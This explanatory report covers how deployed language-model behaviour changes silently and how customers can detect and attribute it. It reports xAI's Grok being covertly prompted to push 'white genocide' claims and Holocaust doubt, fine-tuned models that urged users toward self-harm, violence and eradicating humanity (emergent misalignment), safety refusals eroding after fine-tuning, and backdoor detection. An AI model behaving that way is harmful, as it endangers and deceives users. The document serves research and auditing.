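xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, explained two faults in its chatbot Grok in a very different way. In February 2025 Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. As *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'* recounts, the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed a rogue employee for the instruction, and the company removed it once users pointed it out.

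On May 14, 2025, Grok started to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 that morning to the prompt of the bot that answers posts on X. The change, which xAI said violated its policies, directed the bot to give a particular response on a political topic. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) notes that xAI did not disclose who had made the change, although the person had got around its review process.

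xAI found the cause quickly because somebody had edited a text at a recorded time, whereas Anthropic had to search through several layers of software. But xAI explained less. Anthropic printed the harmful instruction and described how its checks had missed it. xAI mainly established that the person had lacked permission, which matters for discipline inside the company but not for anyone who relied on Grok. xAI controlled the prompt and the review process, so from the outside the change was the vendor's, whoever typed it.

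Nobody outside xAI could judge how far the edit's effects reached without seeing its text. When Grok later expressed doubt that six million Jews had died in the Holocaust, xAI attributed this to the same edit, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. That may be true, but an instruction about one political topic would not obviously produce skepticism about another.

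### What release notes and published prompts record

xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts, with a list of changes, on the code-sharing site GitHub. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* describes xAI and Anthropic as two of the few major AI companies that made their prompts public at the time. A customer with dated copies of a prompt can at least check whether its wording changed when the answers did. The copies help only if they match the live text, however. Someone who can evade a company's review may also be able to change the live prompt without updating the public one, just as engineers in Boston could edit an alert without an entry in the change log. A copy that the live system published automatically would be safer.

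A published prompt would have shown the length limits in Claude Code, but not the reasoning setting, the deletions or the misrouted requests, which were not part of its text. A prompt can also be hard to interpret. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user still found instructions to be brief after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user quoted phrases such as "short and concise", not the 25-word limit, so Anthropic may have removed the harmful lines and left milder ones. The user's script, which countered five supposed problems at once, reportedly improved the output. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the improvement doesn't show which of the five problems mattered.

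Release notes cover more than prompts, but they describe what a vendor meant to do. Anthropic announced the lower effort setting in the notes for version 2.1.68 of Claude Code, where it called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" and explained how to change the setting. The notes mentioned only Opus 4.6 and subscribers to two plans, but the postmortem lists Sonnet 4.6 as affected too. The same release moved users who had selected Opus 4 or 4.1 on Anthropic's own service to Opus 4.6. Any of them who missed the notes could have noticed a difference without knowing they had a new model.

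Even a complete note to customers on March 26 could have described only the intended deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour, because nobody at Anthropic knew that the caching fault was repeating the deletion. A customer who read the note might still have connected it with Claude's forgetfulness.

Attribution is also harder when several changes arrive together. Anthropic's *Week 16 · April 13–17, 2026* (2026), a digest for Claude Code users, covers versions 2.1.105 to 2.1.113. That week, users got Opus 4.7, a new effort level, a differently packaged program and the length limits. Anyone who switched to Opus 4.7 on April 16 and disliked the results would naturally have blamed the new model. Only a comparison with someone who had stayed on Opus 4.6 and received the same limits could have raised doubts about that explanation.

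One commenter quoted by InfoQ wanted Anthropic to at least tell users whenever it changed the system prompt. The company has promised to test every such change on each model, release risky changes gradually and have more of its staff use the public version. It has also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and opened an account on X to explain product decisions. Anthropic does not promise in the postmortem to announce each prompt change.

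## Model endpoints that change without notice

Programmers who were suspicious of Claude Code could in principle read what it sent from their computers. A customer whose software calls a model directly already knows what text it sends to the endpoint, the network address where a vendor or hosting company serves a particular model, but sees only the answer that comes back. If the answers change without announcement, the customer can learn more only by sending more requests. With some methods, checking an endpoint every hour now costs less than a dollar a year.

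An early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Half the numbers were prime and the June version called nearly every number composite, so it did about as well as random guessing. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the June version mostly skipped, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. Without that instruction, even the March version scored only 59.6%. An upgrade can therefore break a prompt that used to work, but OpenAI had openly labeled these versions as different, so a customer would have known that there were two.

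### What pinning a version fixes

Version pinning means requesting a dated version of a model, which should stay the same. The name "gpt-4o" is an alias that OpenAI can point to a newer version at any time, while "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" refers to one version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) lists relying on the alias alone as a bad practice in software that uses language models. It recommends pinning the dated name and recording it with every run.

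In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documentation of nine companies that serve their own models. All nine used dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only five documented a name that customers could pin, and only two published a list of the versions their aliases currently pointed to. DeepSeek has offered the alias "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has served several model versions under it. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to verify that the model answering requests was the one described in its safety documents, though this lack of evidence does not show that any of them had swapped a model.

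Even a pinned name does not guarantee the same behavior. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a Claude model whose name Anthropic documents as fixed, with a promise not to update its weights or configuration. In later results, one component of the model's bias had halved since June, while a related one was exactly the same. The model had used its optional reasoning step in 59% of runs in June, but used it in every run in the configuration the researchers later recovered. Whether this breaks Anthropic's promise depends on what "configuration" covers. Customers have no setting that pins the serving software.

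In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year after the first test in September 2025, the vendors had retired two of the four original models and withdrawn a third from the route Facchini had used. The fourth was still available under its old name, but the extra money it gave to founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Facchini calls this version drift and distinguishes it from product drift, in which a vendor replaces or removes the model behind a name. The vendors promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, and in both cases that Facchini could check, the vendor gave less notice than it had promised.

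Measurements a year apart cannot show when the fourth model changed, or whether it changed all at once. A customer trying to match a change to a vendor's release notes, or to its own change log, needs a date, so it must measure much more often.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Even an unchanged endpoint can give different answers to the same request, and a test for changes has to allow for this. Some of this variation is deliberate and is controlled by a setting called temperature, which determines how randomly the model picks each token. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so identical requests should get identical answers.

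Identical requests to an unchanged model often produce different answers, even at a temperature of zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open Qwen model 1,000 times at that setting. The model gave 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

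The cause is rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it rounds the result back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. The order of the additions therefore affects the result.

Servers process several customers' requests in one batch, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which customers cannot see or control. Successive requests may also go to different chips. The resulting numerical differences are usually tiny, but they can decide which token ranks first when two are almost equally likely.

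Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, its version took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests instead of 26. If vendors accepted the slowdown, customers would hardly need statistics, because a single different answer to the same prompt at a temperature of zero would reveal a change.

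### Tracking log probabilities

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses the log probabilities that some endpoints return along with the text. A log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives a possible next token, so a probability of 0.61 becomes about −0.5. Endpoints that support the feature return log probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These values can reveal a change in the model even when the token it writes stays the same.

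The test sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and repeats the request in two periods, or windows. It then averages each candidate token's log probability within each window. If a token is missing from one response's list, the test uses the lowest value on that list, because the true value cannot be higher. The test statistic, S, is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

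S = (1/n) × Σ |a₁(i) − a₂(i)|

Here n is the number of tokens, and a₁(i) and a₂(i) are token i's averages in the first and second windows. An invented example has two tokens and three requests in each window.

| Request | Log probability of "Hello" | Log probability of "The" |
|---|---|---|
| First window, request 1 | −0.48 | −1.96 |
| First window, request 2 | −0.50 | −2.00 |
| First window, request 3 | −0.52 | −2.04 |
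| **First window, average** | **−0.50** | **−2.00** |
| Second window, request 1 | −0.58 | −1.76 |
| Second window, request 2 | −0.60 | −1.80 |
| Second window, request 3 | −0.62 | −1.84 |
| **Second window, average** | **−0.60** | **−1.80** |

The averages differ by 0.10 for "Hello" and 0.20 for "The", so S is 0.15. The test checks whether chance could explain this by repeatedly shuffling the responses between the windows and recalculating S. If the endpoint has not changed, it shouldn't matter which window a response came from, and shuffled windows should often differ as much as the real ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the original.

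There are 20 ways to divide six responses between two windows of three. Only the real division and the same division with the windows swapped give an S of 0.15, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. This is above the usual cutoff of 0.05, even though the two windows do not overlap, because three requests per window are too few. With ten requests per window, there are 184,756 divisions, and the p-value can fall to about 0.00001.

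### Results on known changes

To measure the test's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They trained some versions slightly further, removed some of the weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They compared their method with two others. One checks whether a model's accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions has changed, and the other, model equality testing, compares longer pieces of text. The AUC measures how well each method separates changed models from unchanged ones.

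| Method | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Cost of a year of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap considerably, so log probability tracking's advantage in accuracy over the algebra questions is less certain than its advantage in cost. The costs are for sending each method's prompts once an hour at GPT-4.1 prices. Log probability tracking is cheap because it needs only one prompt and a one-token answer.

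The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. It did much worse with low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which trains a small set of added numbers instead of all the weights, and the other methods also did poorly. In one model, a single low-rank step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. But a small change to the weights can still matter if it affects the topic a customer cares about, and the prompt "x" is unrelated to drug doses.

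### Four months of hourly checks

Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" to 189 commercial endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The third column of the table gives the total tracking time across each company's endpoints.

| Company | Endpoints | Years of tracking | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
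| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Any company can host such a model with its own software, chips and settings, so these endpoints can be less stable than customers might expect from published weights that do not change. The larger number of open-weight endpoints in the study explains only part of the difference. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had three suspected changes in 11.3 years of tracking, while the other seven companies had 34 in 31.5 years.

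The researchers had no independent record of when each endpoint changed, and they chose a strict rule to avoid false alarms. Every hour, they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. They would not have reported the change in the invented example, which had an S of 0.15.

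The field study was therefore much less sensitive than the benchmark, and OpenAI's zero means only that the researchers saw no large, sudden shift. A change that a company introduced gradually over several weeks could go unnoticed because each day would look much like the day before. A fault like Anthropic's routing error could also go unnoticed in its early weeks, because a day's 24 samples would usually include none of the few affected requests.

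Some alarms come from the same event, and some are unimportant. Two of the suspected changes on free endpoints also appeared on the paid versions of the same models. In one case at Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts text to tokens.

The researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Nebius's answer makes the alarms more believable in general but doesn't confirm any of them. A paying customer might get a better answer, but it too could offer only a date and a shift in some numbers as evidence.

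### Endpoints that return only text

Most endpoints do not return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that offers access to many companies' models, 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach returned them. Access can also suddenly become more expensive. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, but not on its own service.

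Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text itself. They collect several answers to each prompt from the endpoint and from a trusted reference, which can be a copy of the published weights or the same endpoint at an earlier date. They then count the positions at which two answers have the same token, or the same character if the models divide text differently:

distance = average matches within the first set + average matches within the second − 2 × average matches between the sets

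Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, and two answers from different sources match at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the sources were the same, the distance would be close to zero. Shuffling the answers between the sets gives a p-value, as in log probability tracking.

With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected a real difference about three times in four. The differences came from quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money, and from watermarks, which leave a hidden statistical pattern in the text. The test did worse in the comparison by Chauvin and colleagues, probably because the changes in their benchmark were much smaller.

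In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and one was about as far from the original Llama model as GPT-3.5 was. Endpoints at Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI and that the company did not see the results before publication.

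An endpoint that fails the test may not give worse answers. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints correlated only moderately with the difference in their accuracy. But comparing an endpoint with published weights can reveal a fault present from the first day, which comparing it with its own past cannot.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a much cheaper way to detect model changes from output text alone. B3IT looks for border inputs, which are prompts whose two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, most prompts always get the same first token, but tiny rounding differences are enough to make a border input's first token alternate between the two. If the model changes even slightly, usually only one of them still appears.

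To find border inputs, the researchers send many short prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference, and each later check needs only three answers per prompt. On a benchmark similar to the earlier one, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while model equality testing reached 0.88 for $67. The team found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints it searched.

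The team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Unlike the earlier field study, this one could match an alarm to a public record. Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer model twice the size on January 29, 2026, according to its changelog. Customers who read the changelog could have known, but their software would have kept requesting the old name and getting answers. The researchers suspect that two other alarms, on a DeepSeek model at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, came from a similar replacement, because Together AI had redirected that model too. However, Together AI's changelog is weak evidence of what the other two companies did.

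### Checking what a reseller supplies

A customer that buys access through a reseller also has to consider that the model may never have been the advertised one. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) separates this question from whether the setup behind a single dated model name has changed since last month. Methods for identifying models often average out the small variations that drift monitoring needs to detect.

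*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to three unofficial resellers. At one of them, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official versions on two sets of difficult mathematics and science questions.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a cheaper way to do this kind of check. The test asks a model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colors. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the frequencies work as a fingerprint. An audit asks five such questions 50 times each, and the researchers estimated its cost at between $0.003 and $0.048 for four of the models. The customer first has to collect a reference from the official endpoint, which cost less than $1 per model. Across 240 pairings of an advertised model with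 a substitute, the test clearly separated honest service from substitution, even within one family of models.

However, the right model can also fail the audit if its settings are different. When the researchers added an instruction to answer in lowercase or in JSON format, the audit flagged the genuine DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time. A reseller might add such an instruction for a harmless reason. A customer who accused the reseller of fraud because of a failed audit could therefore be wrong, although the reseller would still be altering the customer's requests.

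Miao and colleagues can also estimate which substitute best fits the answers. In simulations with five responses per question, they picked the right one 98% of the time. But they assumed that the substitute was among the 15 candidates and that its settings matched the reference, and a customer could not be sure of either.

### Narrowing down the cause

These tests show that answers have changed and roughly when, but not whether the cause was new weights, new chips, a hidden instruction or a routing error. A customer can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time, if it saved complete requests while the system still worked. A complete request includes the user's question, the instructions, the retrieved documents, the settings and the exact model name.

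| Check | If the answers match the old ones | If the answers match the new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Replay saved requests to the same endpoint | The cause is probably in what the customer now sends | Something at the endpoint has probably changed |
| Send the saved requests to another host of the same model | The first host's software, hardware or settings are the likely cause | Both hosts may have made the same change, or the second may always have differed |
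| Put current questions to the system with the old prompt | The new prompt is the likely cause | The questions, the documents or the endpoint may have changed |

A customer who compares two hosts of the same model to trace a behavior change should repeat each request several times, and should also have compared the hosts before the trouble began. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) monitored several hosts of the same Kimi model in November 2025. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's creator, was completely stable, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's registered a change. The model was therefore an unlikely cause, but a customer who compared the two hosts only once could have mistaken DeepInfra's usual variation for a new fault.

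The same monitoring led to one of the few confirmed causes in this field. In December 2025 it flagged a change at another host, Parasail, whose staff confirmed that they had switched to a different hardware provider after a machine failed. No outside test could have identified the failed machine. The cause could be confirmed because the monitoring showed when the change happened, and Parasail had a record of what it had done then and was willing to share it.

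Replaying requests can also help show how much of a change came from the endpoint and how much from the customer. Suppose the hospital's dosing assistant used to refer 10% of a saved set of questions to a pharmacist. When the hospital replays the saved requests unaltered, the assistant refers 12%. When it replays the same questions with today's instructions and guidelines, the assistant refers 30%. The endpoint then seems to account for two percentage points of the increase and the hospital's own changes for the other 18, though the two points may be chance if the set is small.

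The hospital has not measured how the old endpoint behaves with today's instructions. Without that measurement, it cannot tell how much of the change arose only from the combination of the new instructions and the new endpoint, as with the new ward and the bed shortage. The hospital can take the measurement on a pinned older version if the vendor still offers it and the serving software has not changed too much.

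A hospital that buys a finished assistant usually can't save complete requests, because the vendor's harness adds text the hospital never sees. The hospital can repeat its own questions through the product, but this tests the harness and the endpoint together, and only the vendor can test them separately. Contracts can also discourage testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies' terms either restricted benchmarking or prohibited competitive uses in ways that might deter outside evaluation.

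*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers treat a model update like any other software update, with regression tests and an automatic gate that blocks any version that fails. This works well when the customer decides whether to adopt a new version. But when an endpoint changes under the same name, the new behavior has reached users by the time a test fails. The customer can then only switch to another host, return to an older version if one is available, or pause the system while looking for the cause.

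## Fine-tuned models with two authors

A customer that calls a vendor's model can replay saved requests to find out which side changed. This is harder after the customer has fine-tuned the model, because the vendor's original training and the customer's data have both shaped its weights. Even if the base model passes every test and the data looks unremarkable, the fine-tuned model can behave in a way that neither party expected.

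### Insecure code and harmful answers

The clearest example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated questions. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer containing an undisclosed security flaw. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and advocated eradicating humanity, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind.

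How often this happened depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions that the researchers fixed in advance. They picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting, so 6% is the fairer estimate. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

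Betley and colleagues used two control conditions. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. In the other control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the requests explained that it was for a security course, and the misalignment largely disappeared. A customer who reviewed only the answers would have seen no difference between this dataset and the original insecure-code dataset. The second result may not hold for every model. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

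In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers caused misalignment, and the correct ones did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and a reviewer is more likely to miss them.

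### The same data on different models

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained each model separately on secure and insecure code, had each version complete 240 neutral sentence openings, and scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. The effect is the difference between the two versions' scores. For the open-weight models, they ran the training twice, changing only the seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training.

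| Base model | Parameters | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models showed no such effect. The same bad data could therefore lead to threats of violence with one base model and no noticeable change with another. For three of the models, the result also depended on the seed, so a customer that retrains with the same data, base model and settings can get a behavior change that neither the customer nor the vendor chose.

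The vendor's default settings can also contribute to misalignment. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, the effect fell from 2.38 points to 0.56. The model still learned 97.7% of the coding task. By Thompson's test, the default learning rate and the data were therefore both causes of most of the misalignment. In the open-weight models that became misaligned, stopping training early avoided the problem, and the models had still learned 93% of the task on average. But OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide the intermediate versions of the model that a customer would need to choose a stopping point.

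That remedy may be less general than it sounds. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found that, across Qwen and Llama models, how often a trained behavior appears outside the subject of its training can be predicted from how often it appears within that subject. Changing the learning rate or the length of training reduced this spread mostly by weakening what the model learned. Restricting training to later layers worked better for unsafe behavior.

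Most customers' data is unlikely to do this much damage. The datasets in these experiments were deliberately bad, and Wang and colleagues found that the effect depended on the fraction of wrong answers. With data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Mixing in ordinary conversations also seems to reduce misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training two base models on three kinds of bad advice, with general chat making up half of each dataset. Only one of the six resulting models, Qwen3-8B trained on risky financial advice, became clearly misaligned, at a rate of 18%.

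*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) goes further and argues that the phenomenon is brittle. Its experiments did produce misalignment, but the results were highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. A few good examples appeared to remove the misalignment almost at once, but differences in response length explained most of the recovery. This is a good reason to distrust quick repairs, including the one reported by Wang and colleagues, in which 200 harmless samples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

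### Why narrow training can have broad effects

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful pattern the base model already contains. A language model learns from text by and about many kinds of people, including villains, and can imitate them. Someone who secretly adds security flaws to a client's code resembles a villain more than a competent assistant, so training on such code may make the model act more like a villain on every subject.

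Experiments on a model's internals support this account. Nadaf found a pattern associated with reckless speakers in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and all the results come from one model.

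*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for the kind of text behind such patterns. The closest matches included recurring stories about villainous characters, domination and harmful agency. This makes the vendor's training data a plausible origin, though it does not prove that the models learned anything from those documents.

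Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart. Another theory is that changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect unrelated behavior, without the model adopting a villainous character.

If the persona account is right, the vendor supplied the pattern and the customer's data strengthened it. Each could have tested for the problem without seeing the other's confidential information. A vendor can fine-tune its own model on standard sets of bad advice before release and publish the results. A customer can test its fine-tuned model on questions outside its field, which it might otherwise see no reason to do. The choice of questions matters. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code scored zero on average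 on the original eight questions but became measurably more prone to stereotyping.

### Safety loss from harmless data

Qi and colleagues (2023) found that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken safety training, so that a model complies with dangerous requests it used to refuse. This is probably more relevant to ordinary customers than the later work on insecure code, because their data contain no deliberate errors. Weakened safety training also seems to be a separate problem from emergent misalignment, since Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment just as easily in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

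Later studies found the loss after fine-tuning on ordinary data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 and Mistral models became easier to misuse after training on school mathematics, sentiment classification or code. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites research in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most damage. A customer could hardly guess this from reading the examples. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that filters for toxic content also miss them. One explanation it describes is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which would make its effect easy to disturb.

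The loss isn't inevitable. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 harmless control datasets, and on average the models behaved slightly better afterwards. The main exception was Ministral-3-14B, which became considerably worse after training on secure code. No other combination came close. If that result is not a fluke of a single training run, responsibility for it is hard to assign. The customer could blame the model, because the seven others handled the same data well, and the vendor could blame the data, because the 12 other datasets did the model little harm.

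### When the vendor retires the base model

A customer can also see behavior change without altering its data. When a vendor retires a base model, the customer has to fine-tune the successor, and the same data may affect it differently. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) compared Qwen2-7B with its successor, Qwen2.5-7B, after the same mathematics training. The attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, behaved much alike in both models, but the feed-forward layers, which hold more of the task-specific knowledge, behaved less alike.

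Customers often update their fine-tuning data when the vendor replaces the base model, so either change could have caused a new behavior. Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned a model on its pharmacists' past replies to dosing questions. The vendor retires the base model, so the hospital fine-tunes the successor on the same replies plus the latest year's. The assistant then starts to recommend doses without asking about kidney function when it should ask. To separate the causes, the hospital needs four models, one for each combination of base model and dataset, and it measures how often each one fails to ask.

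| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old base | 4% | 6% |
| New base | 5% | 15% |

With the old data, the new base adds one percentage point (5 − 4). With the old base, the new data add two (6 − 4). Together they add 11 (15 − 4), so eight points arise only from the combination:

interaction = 15 − 5 − 6 + 4 = 8

If the bottom left figure had been 14% instead of 5%, the main cause would have been the new base, and if the top right figure had been 14%, it would have been the new data. With the actual figures, the vendor can correctly show that its new model works well with the old data, and the hospital can correctly show that its new replies work well with the old model, but neither test reveals most of the problem.

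Averaging over the two possible orders, as with the Shapley values for hospital risk models, assigns five points to the base and six to the data. These shares are a poor guide to the repair, because undoing either change would fix most of the problem. Going back to the old data would remove ten of the 11 points, and going back to the old base would remove nine. Once the vendor has retired the old base, only going back to the old data is still possible.

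The retirement also sets a deadline for the comparison. The hospital can train the new base on the old data at any time, and it can save the old assistant's answers. But it has to train the old base on the new data before the vendor retires that base. If the vendor gives 60 days' notice, the hospital has two months to collect the new data, train the model and test it. A customer that uses an open-weight model can avoid this problem by keeping a copy.

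Chance can also distort the result. If the hospital puts a separate random sample of 500 questions to each model, the standard error of the interaction is about 2.3 percentage points, so an interaction of eight points is convincing. With 100 questions per model, the standard error is about 5.2 points, and the same result could easily be luck. These standard errors account only for the choice of questions. The random seed used in training also affects the result, so the hospital should train each of the four versions more than once.

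Domingues and colleagues provide real figures for the same data on older and newer bases. They express a rise in harmful behavior as a share of the room left for it to rise:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 40% is a shift of 0.25. The middle column gives the average over 13 harmful datasets and eight kinds of behavior, excluding questions on the same subject as the training data. The last column shows how much more often a model invented facts after training on invented facts.

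| Base model | Average shift | Shift in the trained behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.930 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (newer) | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.479 |
| Gemma-4-31B (newer) | 0.079 | 0.010 |

The newer models look far safer, but they also seem to have learned almost nothing of what the data were meant to teach. The last column is a rough check based on only 23 questions. Qwen3.8-27B's design may explain its result, since low-rank fine-tuning reached the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. The researchers confirmed that the training had run properly. A customer that reused its old data and settings with this model might therefore get an assistant that ignores the house rules, and could wrongly blame the data.

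### Comparing models from the inside

The four-model comparison shows which ingredient matters, but not how the training changed the model. Researchers can investigate that change by comparing activations, the numbers a model calculates at its intermediate layers while it processes text.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, most of which are inactive at any moment. They ran the same 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning and measured how much each of 2.1 million features had strengthened. To test which features affected behavior, they took the 1,000 with the largest increases, then strengthened each one in the original model and weakened it in the fine-tuned ones. Ten had a strong effect. The most important, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined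 and could sometimes be used to detect misalignment before ordinary tests did.

Looking only for features that grew stronger can miss part of the change. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features that weakened during the harmful training. Strengthening some of them again made the misaligned models behave better.

A simpler method needs no list of features:

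difference = fine-tuned model's activations − base model's activations

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) calculates the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on the first few tokens of random text unrelated to the fine-tuning. Converting this difference into words often reveals the subject of the training. Amplifying the difference and adding it to the model's activations makes the model produce text that resembles the training data. An AI agent given these results, but not the training data, can then try to describe what the fine-tuning was for. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) extends the method to detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers.

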